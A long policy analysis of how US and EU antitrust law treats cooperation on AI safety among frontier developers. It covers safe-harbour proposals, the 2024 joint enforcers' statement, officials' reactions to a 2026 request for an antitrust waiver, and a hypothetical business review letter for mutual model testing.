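The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute hoped that a safe harbour for AI would limit the need for "heavy-handed regulation". It wanted to protect cooperation on AI security, which concerns attacks on a system, and on AI safety, which concerns whether the system behaves as intended. It also asked the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cyber threats, which does not cover jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards) or data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data).

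The institute's case was stronger on security. It cited a memo of 23 April 2026 in which the White House said that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and promised to help companies coordinate against them. The institute's proposal on safety may be too broad, because it would cover hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. Developers compete to reduce these, since a more accurate model is a better product. A loosely worded safe harbour could let them agree on how many errors are acceptable.

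The Mercatus Center also generally favours markets over regulation, but its comment, by former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott, paid more attention to limits. In passages that the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, Abbott would deny protection to bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers. Companies would also lose protection if they exchanged sensitive information unnecessarily, or shut others out of a project without a technical or investment reason. These rules might protect a shared testing laboratory but would not protect an agreed slowdown.

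ICLE also wanted enforcers to be more cautious about algorithmic pricing and online platforms' contracts with sellers, so its AI proposals were part of a broader case for restraint. It asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for joint research, modelled on EU rules. Companies that outgrew either limit would keep their protection for two years.

Those percentages would do little to protect the largest AI developers, but ICLE also proposed safe harbours that did not depend on market share. One would protect exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, if companies left out prices and other sensitive commercial data. Congress had already exempted some of these exchanges from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but the act has an expiry date, so companies would need to check that it is still in force. Another safe harbour would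 let companies pool AI training data through an independent body, if they aggregated or anonymised the data and let others join on equal terms.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether large companies should get any protection. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and argues on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech", supported safe harbours for some kinds of cooperation. These would cover joint work on testing models and sharing information about misuse, such as attacks that make a model write malware and how well the fixes work. The firm would exclude companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. Those companies could still cooperate, but they would have to defend their cooperation under the rule of reason.

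The firm suggested identifying those industries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. A market of five companies with 20% each would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the agencies defined the market as frontier models, the leading developers would probably lose the safe harbour.

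That would suit the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz invests in, although the firm is right that collusion is more dangerous among companies that dominate a market. The drawback for safety is that the leading developers probably have the most to report, because they have the most capable models and very large numbers of users. Start-ups would benefit from those reports too.

Andreessen Horowitz also disputes that uncertainty deters large companies. It argues that they have often kept collaborating while start-ups could not take the legal risk, and cites Microsoft's adoption of a Google standard for connecting AI agents. One technical standard is not much evidence, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing also supports this argument. In April 2026, with no guidelines in force, Anthropic shared a preview of its Mythos model with companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple for defensive security work.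 According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a commentator soon warned that the coalition might violate the Sherman Act.

By contrast, ICLE argues that most of the damage is in projects that never happen, which nobody can observe. Both views may be right if large developers are going ahead with cooperation that helps them commercially while dropping safety work that does not.

Sayyed, a former director of policy planning at the FTC, wanted the agencies to give more weight to long-term benefits, even when a project reduces competition at first. Developers could use that reasoning to defend time spent on safety, though they would still have to prove the benefits. Sayyed's proposed safe harbour for innovation would not cover companies that already compete substantially, so it would suit a frontier developer working with a small safety company better than it would suit two frontier developers.

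Other contributors were more wary of detailed rules or of special treatment for safety. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warned the agencies that overly prescriptive guidance could stifle useful cooperation. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November said that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, but still wanted some guidance, partly because it would set limits.

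### Since the comments closed

On 1 July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the agencies were still revising the guidelines. A week later the Justice Department revived business review letters. By October the FTC had also announced a guidance programme to strengthen consumer protection and safeguard competition, according to Law360's *Contact Lens Rule's Evolution Steers FTC Guidance Program*. It is unclear whether the programme will cover cooperation between competitors.

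Assefi has left the Justice Department since the inquiry began, and Ferguson may not be eager to accommodate AI companies. In September he doubted the sincerity of those that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His scepticism does not rule out a safe harbour for something as modest as sharing reports of attacks.

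New guidelines might not last. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred guidance to an act of Congress because agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance once it is out of date, but that flexibility is a risk for companies that have already invested in a joint project.

The 2000 guidelines dealt with a related problem. In one example, 25 banks set up a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other. Ten years later, the network has 900 members and 60% of the machines in one area, and the agreement may have become harmful. The FTC and DOJ said they would take account of large investments that members had made in reliance on the agreement. The agencies could make a similar promise to companies that invest in reliance on a safe harbour, and give them time to wind up a project if a later administration withdraws the safe harbour.

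## What did the 2024 joint statement on AI competition say?

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities published a joint statement on generative AI, warning that a few large companies could come to control the technology. The signatories were Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner for competition; Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA; Jonathan Kanter, head of the Antitrust Division; and Lina Khan, chair of the FTC. They neither encouraged nor discouraged cooperation on safety, and their text does not contain the word "safety".

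### The risks they listed

*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about foundation models, the large general models on which companies build AI products. Making one takes specialised chips, a lot of computing power and data, and scarce experts. The enforcers worried first that the few companies controlling these inputs could exploit shortages and shape the technology to suit themselves.

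They also feared that companies already powerful in digital markets would extend that power into AI, for example through their control of the channels by which AI reaches customers. In a speech on 28 June 2024 (reprinted by IEU Monitoring, 2024), Vestager said the European Commission was already asking about one such channel, Google's arrangement with Samsung to pre-install a small Gemini model on some devices.

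The last risk on the list was that major companies would use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase on AI* in April, Cardell had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The enforcers accepted that some of these arrangements might be harmless.

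The enforcers included "other connections between firms" in this risk, a phrase broad enough to cover a safety body such as the Frontier Model Forum, though they probably didn't have such bodies in mind. They said they would scrutinise deals "between incumbents and newcomers", and Morgan Lewis' *Global regulators issue joint statement on competition in the generative AI sector* (2024) reads their concerns as mainly about companies that withhold inputs from rivals or extend their power from one market into another. The statement contains little about agreements between direct competitors, such as frontier developers that test one another's models.

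One existing safety commitment comes close to the third risk. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project nears building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead argues that keeping this promise could amount to an illegal restriction of output, because the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. Whatever the reason for the help, an enforcer worried about partnerships would notice that the market had lost a leading competitor.

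### The principles and the warning about algorithms

The four enforcers offered three principles that they thought would generally help competition:

- **Fair dealing:** companies with market power should not use tactics that shut others out.
- **Interoperability:** AI products and their inputs should be able to work with those of other companies.
- **Choice:** customers should have real alternatives and be able to switch, and investments in newcomers should not become a way around merger control.

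Fair dealing and choice were already among six principles the CMA had proposed. Two others, transparency and accountability, have more to do with safety, but the joint statement did not adopt them as principles. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* had found that businesses using a model need information from its developer to judge how reliable and safe it is. The CMA also heard that competition gives developers strong reasons to be open about their models' performance, but weaker reasons to be open about their models' weaknesses. This gives some support to a common reporting standard, since a developer that is alone in publishing its model's flaws may lose customers to competitors that don't publish theirs.

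The enforcers then warned that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information, fix prices or "collude on other terms or business strategies". They meant software in ordinary markets as well as generative AI. In March 2024 the two US agencies had filed their views in a case about algorithms and hotel room prices. Kanter cited that filing in May, in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, when he said that setting prices with rivals is concerted action whether or not the rivals use an algorithm to do it.

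The warning could apply if developers automated their safety cooperation. Suppose they all sent test results on unreleased models to a shared program, which then recommended a release date to each of them. If they had agreed to follow the recommendations, they would be coordinating their release plans, and using a program to choose the dates would not help them. A program that only described each failure and suggested a repair would be much easier to defend.

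### Privacy and security

The sentence closest to the subject of safety is in the statement's principle on interoperability: "Any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security will be closely scrutinized." The enforcers had in mind companies that don't want competitors' products to work with their own and give the familiar excuse that opening their systems would expose users' data. For example, the maker of a phone's operating system might cite security when it refuses to let a rival's AI assistant read messages. The enforcers said they would check such claims but did not call them false.

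"Security" here probably means the protection of data and systems. The statement uses the word only one other time, in a passage on companies that misuse consumers' data to train their models, where it again appears beside "privacy". Neither passage is about a model that helps somebody build a weapon or deceives its developer. The enforcers also promised to act before risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms". The risks they had just described were mostly about market power, along with a general risk that companies might develop or use AI in ways that harm consumers and businesses, so the phrase probably doesn't refer to catastrophe.

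The sentence about interoperability also concerns a company's refusal to connect with others, which it can do alone. It is not a warning against joint safety testing, but it might become relevant if several developers agreed to block any product that failed their common test. An enforcer would then ask whether the test measured a real danger and whether the developers could have addressed that danger by less drastic means.

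### Reading the silence on cooperation

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, published on 8 July 2024, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to make clear that collaboration on AI safety was "not only allowed, but also expected". The think tank suggested a joint statement as one way to do this. It wanted the agencies to encourage companies to work together as long as they shared nothing about prices or business plans, much as the agencies had done for cyber threats in 2014.

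Fifteen days later the agencies issued a joint statement that gave no assurance about safety. That doesn't mean they had rejected the idea. Four authorities had to agree on the text and had probably settled most of it before the article appeared, and its subject was the power of large companies. The CMA and the Commission, which apply different laws, would also have had to agree to any such assurance.

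The signatories said that competition questions in AI would be "fact-specific" and left existing law as it was, so the statement's silence on safety cooperation should not be read as permission. When they signed, an American company planning a joint safety project could still consult the 2000 guidelines, which the agencies withdrew that December.

Brookings may also have underestimated how hard an assurance would be to write. It argued that AI safety information, like cyber threat information, is technical and very different from business plans, but it overlooked test results from unreleased models, which could reveal those plans. Brookings also cited the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics as an example of standards that serve the public, although the Supreme Court rejected that society's safety defence in 1978. An enforcer might therefore hesitate to approve safety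 standards without seeing what they restrict.

### What the signatories said about safety elsewhere

Kanter came closest to endorsing cooperation. The New York Times asked him whether media outlets should be allowed to work together to suppress misinformation. According to Brookings, he called this "a thorny issue" and said that the law did not prohibit "efforts to improve safety" under the right circumstances, but that such efforts need not come at the expense of competition. Brookings thought the same logic should apply to AI. That may be right, but Kanter was answering a question about the media and did not say what the right circumstances were. In the May speech, which was about AI, he mentioned the debates about safety and security in one sentence before turning to competition.

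Cardell addressed the issue more directly, but only in answer to a question. She said that safety and security were outside the CMA's direct remit but had important connections with competition. One was that having several models, with appropriate safeguards, could limit the damage when one goes wrong. This argument is reasonable for some failures, since a single flaw could affect every hospital if they all used the same model. It is weaker for a model that can help make a biological weapon, because a dangerous user needs only one model with weak safeguards and has more chances of finding one when there are more developers.

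She also warned that safety standards must not block "innovators and challengers". She welcomed such standards, but noted that the largest technology companies were heavily involved in writing them. Frontier developers could reduce the risk to smaller companies by letting them help write a standard and by keeping compliance costs low, but they could not remove it altogether, because thoroughly testing a powerful model is expensive.

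Khan (2023) was concerned that large companies would ask for special treatment. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, she said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" and that companies should not use claims of innovation as cover for breaking them. She did not discuss safety as a justification, but her remarks offered little encouragement to developers hoping for leniency on that ground.

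Two days after signing the joint statement, Lina Khan spoke to start-up founders in San Francisco in favour of open-weights models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) argued that these models could lower costs and free start-ups from dependence on the owners of closed models. She also acknowledged "a serious risk of bad actors", such as people who clone voices for fraud or make sexual images of others without their consent. Competition and safety conflict more sharply here than in most of the signatories' remarks. An agreement among the leading developers not to publish their models' weights might prevent some misuse, but it would also cut off what Khan considered a promising source of competition. She did not say how she would weigh preventing misuse against preserving that competition.

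Vestager said the most about catastrophic risk. In *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics* (Vestager, 2024), she compared AI with nuclear technology and raised the alignment problem, which she described as making sure that a technology with the power to destroy us reflects the societies we want. She said that whether AI threatens humanity's existence was "certainly a debate worth having", but that it should not distract from present harms such as biased decisions about mortgages and medical treatment. She thought any real guarantee of safe AI would take "everyone or no one".

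Vestager was talking about governments when she used that phrase, and her model was the Cold War agreements to limit nuclear weapons. Out of context, the phrase could seem to support an agreement among all the frontier developers. But in the June speech she said that "price fixing is price fixing", whether in cement production or machine learning, and that she sometimes had to remind AI companies that the competition rules applied to them too.

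Vestager also wanted competition authorities to have a say in AI regulation. In a February 2024 speech, *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (European Commission, 2024), she pointed out that even deciding where AI should never be used affects competition. In September, in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (Vestager, 2024), she called on enforcers to make sure that AI rules were consistent with fair competition. She did not see this as a reason to weaken the rules. As she prepared to leave office, she warned against demands to give up European standards on safety and privacy, according to *Beware 'whatever it takes' approach in policing AI revolution, EU's Vestager warns* (Crofts and Newman, 2024).

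All four therefore treated safety mostly as a matter for legislators and other regulators. None said which kinds of safety agreement between competing AI developers would be acceptable.

### The Commission's policy brief

Two months after the joint statement, the Commission's competition department published *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), which briefly discussed agreements between competitors. The paper drew on about 120 contributions on generative AI, most of them from businesses. One of the five risks it listed was that such agreements would weaken competition or allow an unlawful exchange of commercially sensitive information.

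They also explained what could count in an agreement's favour under Article 101. Partners might combine complementary skills to make a better product, or spread technical expertise that leads to further innovation. Developers who shared a method for detecting deception in their models could make both arguments, but the paper does not apply them to safety. It treats AI safety regulation as an outside factor that may affect how the market develops. It also carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

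At the end of September 2024, Vestager summarised the risks under three headings: inputs, distribution, and acquisitions and hiring. She did not mention agreements between competitors, which were evidently not a priority. This is understandable, as the Commission was busy with Microsoft's ties to OpenAI that year.

### Legal status and later fate

The joint statement has no legal force of its own. The signatories wrote that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent", and the FTC repeated the point for the United States in its announcement. The CMA said that signing did not change how it was reviewing the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection, and Amazon and Anthropic. The UK government's website lists the statement as "guidance", but the statement offers companies much less practical help than the US agencies' 2014 policy on cyber threats.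 It contains no safe harbour, no promise about fines and no procedure for asking questions.

The statement therefore gives companies no defense for an agreement and enforcers no basis for a case. The consumers suing in *Buist* could quote it to show that enforcers had long worried about concentration in AI, but that would not help them prove an agreement.

Three of the signatories soon left office. Kanter stepped down on 20 December 2024, the same day as an exit interview reported in *Kanter addresses One Agency Act, US DOJ record on monopoly, mergers* (Vasant and May, 2024). Vestager's term at the Commission also ended that year, and Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair of the FTC in January 2025.

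The US Department of Justice's press release announcing the statement, *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission*, now carries a notice that it is archived and may be outdated. It was last updated on 6 February 2025, soon after the change of administration. This is only weak evidence that the Department disowned the statement. Kanter's speech of May 2024 carries the same notice and was last updated one day earlier, so the Department may have archived its former leaders' pages together. The FTC's announcement and the British copy of the statement have no such notice.

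Formally withdrawing the statement would make little practical difference, since it gave companies no assurance in the first place. The statement also did not answer Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance on safety coordination. In March 2026, Felstead quoted Anthropic as still asking for "clarity on antitrust regulation" so that laboratories would know whether and how they could collaborate on safety standards.

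## What have enforcers said since 2025 about safety as a reason to cooperate?

US enforcers said little in public about AI safety cooperation until September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to permit some of it. Their replies were mostly sceptical, and they objected mainly to an exemption that would let companies slow down together. One senior official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Some of these remarks come from prepared speeches. Others were personal opinions or answers to an interviewer, which are weaker evidence of policy.

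### Gail Slater on competition and regulation

Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division until February 2026, gave two speeches about AI in September 2025, the first at Georgetown University on 16 September. Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater’s Keynote Address* (2025) reports that Slater credited American innovation to competition and warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security. AI companies often cite national security as a reason to work together, especially against Chinese groups that copy their models.

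Two days later, Slater compared "the sledgehammer of regulation to the scalpel of antitrust" in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, a speech at Fordham University in New York. Regulators write rules for a whole industry in advance, while antitrust enforcers act against specific offenders after an offence. Slater thought that only established companies could afford to comply with industry-wide rules, and added that many powerful incumbents lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out.

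The speech did not cover safety agreements between developers. The most closely related passage was about privacy, which Slater said monopolists may use "as a pretext for gatekeeping data and refusing interoperability". The word "safety" appears in the published text only in a footnote to that passage. The footnote quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, political leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

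Vance was talking about regulation, but an enforcer could ask the same question about an agreement between companies, such as one to use a common safety test that start-ups could not afford.

Slater's approach also affected what guidance companies could expect. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC and DOJ Officials Provide New Insights on the Administration’s Antitrust Agenda* (2025) reports that Slater, Dina Kallay and the FTC's Daniel Guarnera all expressed a strong preference for case-by-case antitrust at the same conference. Such officials may be reluctant to write a broad safe harbour. A business review letter suits them better because it deals with one plan at a time, and Kallay invited companies to ask for letters again the following July.

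### Omeed Assefi on collaboration

Omeed Assefi, who took over from Slater as acting head, spoke more directly about cooperation in an interview at a Washington conference on 16 April 2026. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Assefi wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally". But he wanted to make sure companies were not "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", a subject he said his team discussed every day.

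Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese groups that replicated their models. Assefi would not comment on this specifically and said only that the Division monitored it. He was open to "creative solutions" and "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", as long as the Division could still crack down on unlawful collaborations. He was discussing companies that cite national security and competition with China, so it is unclear whether he would have been as flexible about safety.

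A week later the White House promised to help companies coordinate against this kind of copying. But the acting head of the Antitrust Division had publicly declined to say whether the companies' exchange was acceptable, and similar encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

The Division's other public warnings about AI that spring concerned prices. On 14 May Daniel Glad, who heads its criminal enforcement, said the Division would keep focusing on AI as the "hub" of pricing arrangements, in which rivals coordinate through a shared program instead of talking to one another, according to MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026). Developers could avoid this concern by leaving prices out of any system they use to share safety reports.

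### The summer before the request

Employees of AI companies asked for the government's help before Amodei asked for a waiver. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

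Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules and provide a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

The government had already delayed some models by then. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. Neither delay depended on an agreement between the two companies.

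In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited near-weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He was more worried about chips, energy and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze the developers who depend on it. When asked whether four or five major laboratories were enough, Ferguson would not give a number, but said the falling cost of building a competitive model was a good sign.

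These remarks may favour developers who propose a modest joint project, since an enforcer who sees strong competition has less reason to worry about one. They offer less support for an agreed slowdown, which would reduce the pace of releases that Ferguson cited as evidence of competition.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay of 12 September called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation between AI companies. The government could do this through a standards body or waivers, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Amodei warned that the cooperation could otherwise cause antitrust problems. He thought the need was urgent because AI agents might gain the ability to shut down the internet in as little as six months.

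Any of the leading companies could slow down on its own without a waiver. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that competition has driven some of the biggest advances in AI and the White House has encouraged that competition to keep the United States ahead of China. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason not to fall behind. The companies' proposals therefore depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation.

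Accounts of the request differ on how much the companies wanted. Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Reuters reported that he wanted permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. Law360 reported that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

A waiver for conversations would let developers compare what they knew about a danger, while a waiver for a slowdown would also protect the agreement to hold back, which carries the most legal risk. Amodei's essay called for both a coordinated slowdown and a waiver, so officials could reasonably assume that he wanted the waiver to cover the slowdown. Other companies may also have asked for more than he did.

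### OpenAI's question and its answer

At first, OpenAI seemed unsure of the law. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026), published on 14 September, reports that the company had approached members of Congress to find out whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law. Members of Congress can change the law, but they cannot say authoritatively how a court would apply it. The Antitrust Division could at least have told OpenAI whether it intended to sue, and it had reopened its procedure for such questions two months earlier.

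OpenAI may have had good reasons to go to Congress anyway. It may have expected the Division to refuse to clear a slowdown, and only Congress could have protected it from private plaintiffs. Some senators were also receptive. In July, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Adam Schiff of California had introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Yildirim says would give AI laboratories antitrust exemptions to make safety coordination easier. The bill's title suggests it is mainly about attacks and security, so it might not have covered a slowdown.

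*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The headline has only "sought", so the exemption apparently did not survive the negotiations. Prospects for new legislation were poor. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 15 September that it would be "challenging" to get anything done on AI in the near term.

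On the same day, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they did not need an antitrust waiver for this, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). His statement is compatible with what OpenAI had asked Congress, which was about slowing down the industry. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety matters, and companies can do a lot of safety work together without agreeing to delay anything.

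Lehane argued that the law already allowed such coordination, citing airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety. Yildirim adds that some experts saw no need to change the law, relying on the Obama administration's guidance on sharing information about cyber threats.

Both precedents support exchanging warnings and incident reports, but they would not help companies that wanted to restrict their output. For example, airlines can tell one another about a faulty part, but they cannot agree to run fewer flights to make flying safer.

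OpenAI had a tactical reason to deny needing a waiver, because asking for one seems to admit that the plan might be illegal without it. Three days later, consumers sued the four companies over the alleged slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and used the talk of a waiver against them.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, wrote that the leading laboratories wanted to "bend competition rules" and set safety standards for everyone else, and called the result "a cartel by another name". Cohere competes with those laboratories and would gain if they had to work alone. Even so, an enforcer would want to hear from companies like Cohere before clearing a joint standard that might exclude them.

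### The administration's first replies

Attorney General Todd Blanche gave the most cautious reply. In an interview with Bloomberg, he declined to prejudge whether the companies should get an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration, and said that the Justice Department was there to support "whatever policies the President wants to put into place". He described how the government would decide but gave no view on the merits.

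It was also discouraging for the companies because President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown and had lashed out at Anthropic, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026). An exemption that allowed a slowdown would have conflicted with the president's policy.

Ferguson was much blunter at Georgetown on 15 September. He said that if companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described this as the first public sign of how the administration viewed Amodei's idea. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that Trump would set AI policy. His remarks therefore did not commit the FTC to anything, but they are a good indication of how he would receive a request for an exemption.

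He argued that regulation would protect the leading companies from newcomers, and that an exemption would also free them from having to compete with one another. Customers would then have no competition, either from start-ups or among the incumbents, to keep quality up and prices down.

This is a reasonable fear, but making both requests is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company that expected a catastrophe would also want regulation and permission to cooperate. Not every regulation keeps newcomers out, either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill OpenAI was backing, would require independent audits only of the top laboratories, so start-ups would not have to pay for audits until they had grown considerably.

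Ferguson's objection also applies to some companies more than others. Lehane, who was in Washington the same day, supported new regulation but said that OpenAI needed no waiver. A company that requests an advisory opinion or a business review letter is asking how an agency would apply existing law to it, not asking for an exemption. Ferguson said nothing at Georgetown that rules out answering such a request.

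### Europe and the United States at Fordham

On 17 September, a "top U.S. official" gave the most open reply, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Law360 reported this alongside remarks that Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, made that day.

The US official was probably Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General. Ribera was speaking at Fordham's annual antitrust conference. The agenda, Fordham Competition Law Institute's *53rd Annual Conference on International Antitrust Law and Policy*, lists Woodward as the next keynote speaker, followed by a discussion, and lists no other serving US enforcer that day. If it was Woodward, the remark is important because he had been running the Antitrust Division directly since June and could have influenced its answer to a request.

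The official did not indicate what the answer would be. Still, his interest in hearing more is consistent with Kallay's invitation to submit plans, and it is more promising for developers than Ferguson's response. Developers could follow up by describing a specific project that involves no slowdown, such as a shared test for one dangerous capability.

Ribera argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. In an extract from the speech in the European Commission's *Newsroom*, she also said the EU needs rules that apply in advance, such as its Digital Markets Act, because traditional enforcement can come too late in fast-moving digital markets. She had made it a priority to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI.

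Slater had told the same conference a year earlier that acting after the event was one of antitrust's strengths. The two officials disagreed on this, but neither did much to encourage the leading developers to restrict competition among themselves.

Ribera had addressed the problem more generally in Berlin in March, saying that competition enforcement can complement political priorities, "but parliaments decide on political priorities and trade ...". Applied to AI, this would mean that legislators should decide how much competition to give up for safety. The Commission could still consider a safety agreement that also benefits customers, because Article 101(3) already provides for that.

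### "Moat-digging"

By early October the administration was using harsher language. According to a Law360 headline, it had called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging". In business jargon, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away. The headline doesn't name an official, so the phrase may not have been a formal position.

The criticism is close to what Ferguson said at Georgetown, but it puts less emphasis on suspicion and more on what the companies stood to gain. It was a response to the broad exemption, and it does not contradict the official who wanted to hear more about collaborations. An enforcer can refuse to exempt a slowdown and still consistently approve a joint safety test. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November took a similar position, opposing an exemption but welcoming guidance.

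The companies' arguments about catastrophe do not rebut the charge, because a slowdown could both reduce the danger and protect the incumbents. The companies would have a better answer if they exempted newcomers from any restriction, for example by delaying only models above a very high level of capability and leaving smaller companies free to catch up. But that would reassure an enforcer only about start-ups, because the leading developers would still stop competing with one another during the delay.

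### How the two administrations compare

Attitudes to regulation have changed most. The Biden administration's enforcers treated AI safety largely as a matter for legislators and other regulators, and did not mention it in their 2024 joint statement with European authorities. Slater, Vance and Ferguson instead suspected large companies of using safety regulation to protect themselves.

Developers who want a slowdown could follow a regulator's order without antitrust risk, but officials who resist both regulation and an antitrust exemption leave them no legally safe way to slow down together. The Trump administration accepts some delays, as the restrictions on models in the summer of 2026 show, but it seems much more willing to hold back a model itself than to let competitors agree to do so.

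The Trump administration has also been more willing to give companies guidance. It revived business review letters, which had fallen out of use under President Biden, and opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation. It took these steps for businesses in general, months before Amodei's essay, so they are weak evidence of its view of AI safety.

Political control is tighter too since *Trump v. Slaughter*. In September 2026 both Blanche and Ferguson deferred to the president on AI policy.

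The two administrations sound alike, however, on large companies' motives. Lina Khan said in 2023 that AI had no exemption from existing law, and three years later Ferguson was deeply suspicious when companies asked for one. Slater repeated, almost word for word, the 2024 signatories' warning about privacy claims. Khan and Slater both praised open models for helping start-ups, and the 2024 signatories and Ferguson both worried about control of chips.

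A developer should therefore not expect enforcers under a different president to accept a plan that shuts out smaller rivals. Evidence that start-ups can join on fair terms would help with enforcers from either party.

The two administrations differ more over speech, which could affect what developers include in a safety plan. Jonathan Kanter had not ruled out letting media outlets work together against misinformation. In February 2025, Ferguson's FTC opened an inquiry into what he called censorship by technology platforms. That July, the Antitrust Division under Slater told a court that antitrust law helps protect competition between viewpoints in news markets. Slater extended the point to AI, warning that a few foundation models could spread their biases to a wide range of products.

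These officials could see a joint rule on misinformation as an agreement to suppress opinions, even though developers might group misinformation with biological weapons as harms that a model should not assist with. A request that covered only weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems would avoid that objection, and each developer could set its own policy on political content.

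## Could a letter clear an AI safety agreement, and should companies ask for one?

A business review letter could probably clear a plan by frontier developers to test one another's unreleased models, as long as each developer still decided for itself when to release its own, but probably not an agreement to delay releases together. No AI company is publicly known to have asked the Antitrust Division about either, so the example below is hypothetical, and the Division's answers in it are predictions based on its rules and past letters.

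### A hypothetical request: mutual testing

Alder, Birch and Cedar are hypothetical frontier developers. Each has overlooked dangerous behaviour in its own models and suspects a rival's engineers would have caught it sooner. They plan to give one another access to every new model six weeks before release. Each developer's model would be checked by its rivals' testers for whether it can help someone make a biological weapon and whether it can break into computer systems without human help. Two other frontier developers and many start-ups would not take part.

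The companies cannot start until they have an answer. Besides the market details that the Division normally requests for an exchange of information, they would probably have to disclose:

- the draft contract and any oral understanding, including anything the chief executives have said to one another about release dates
- the tests, the access each tester would have, and a sample of the reports the companies would exchange
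- the people in each company who would see a rival's results, and what would stop them from passing the results on
- documents that discuss whether the plan is legal or how it would affect competition.

Those documents could be awkward if, for example, a manager at Birch had written in an email that the tests would at least show when Alder was going to launch. The Division would want to know whether learning Alder's launch date was a reason for the plan or a side effect of it.

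The manager would be right about the side effect. When Alder handed over a model, Birch and Cedar would know that its launch was six weeks away. Birch might then postpone a price cut because it wouldn't have to compete with the new model until then.

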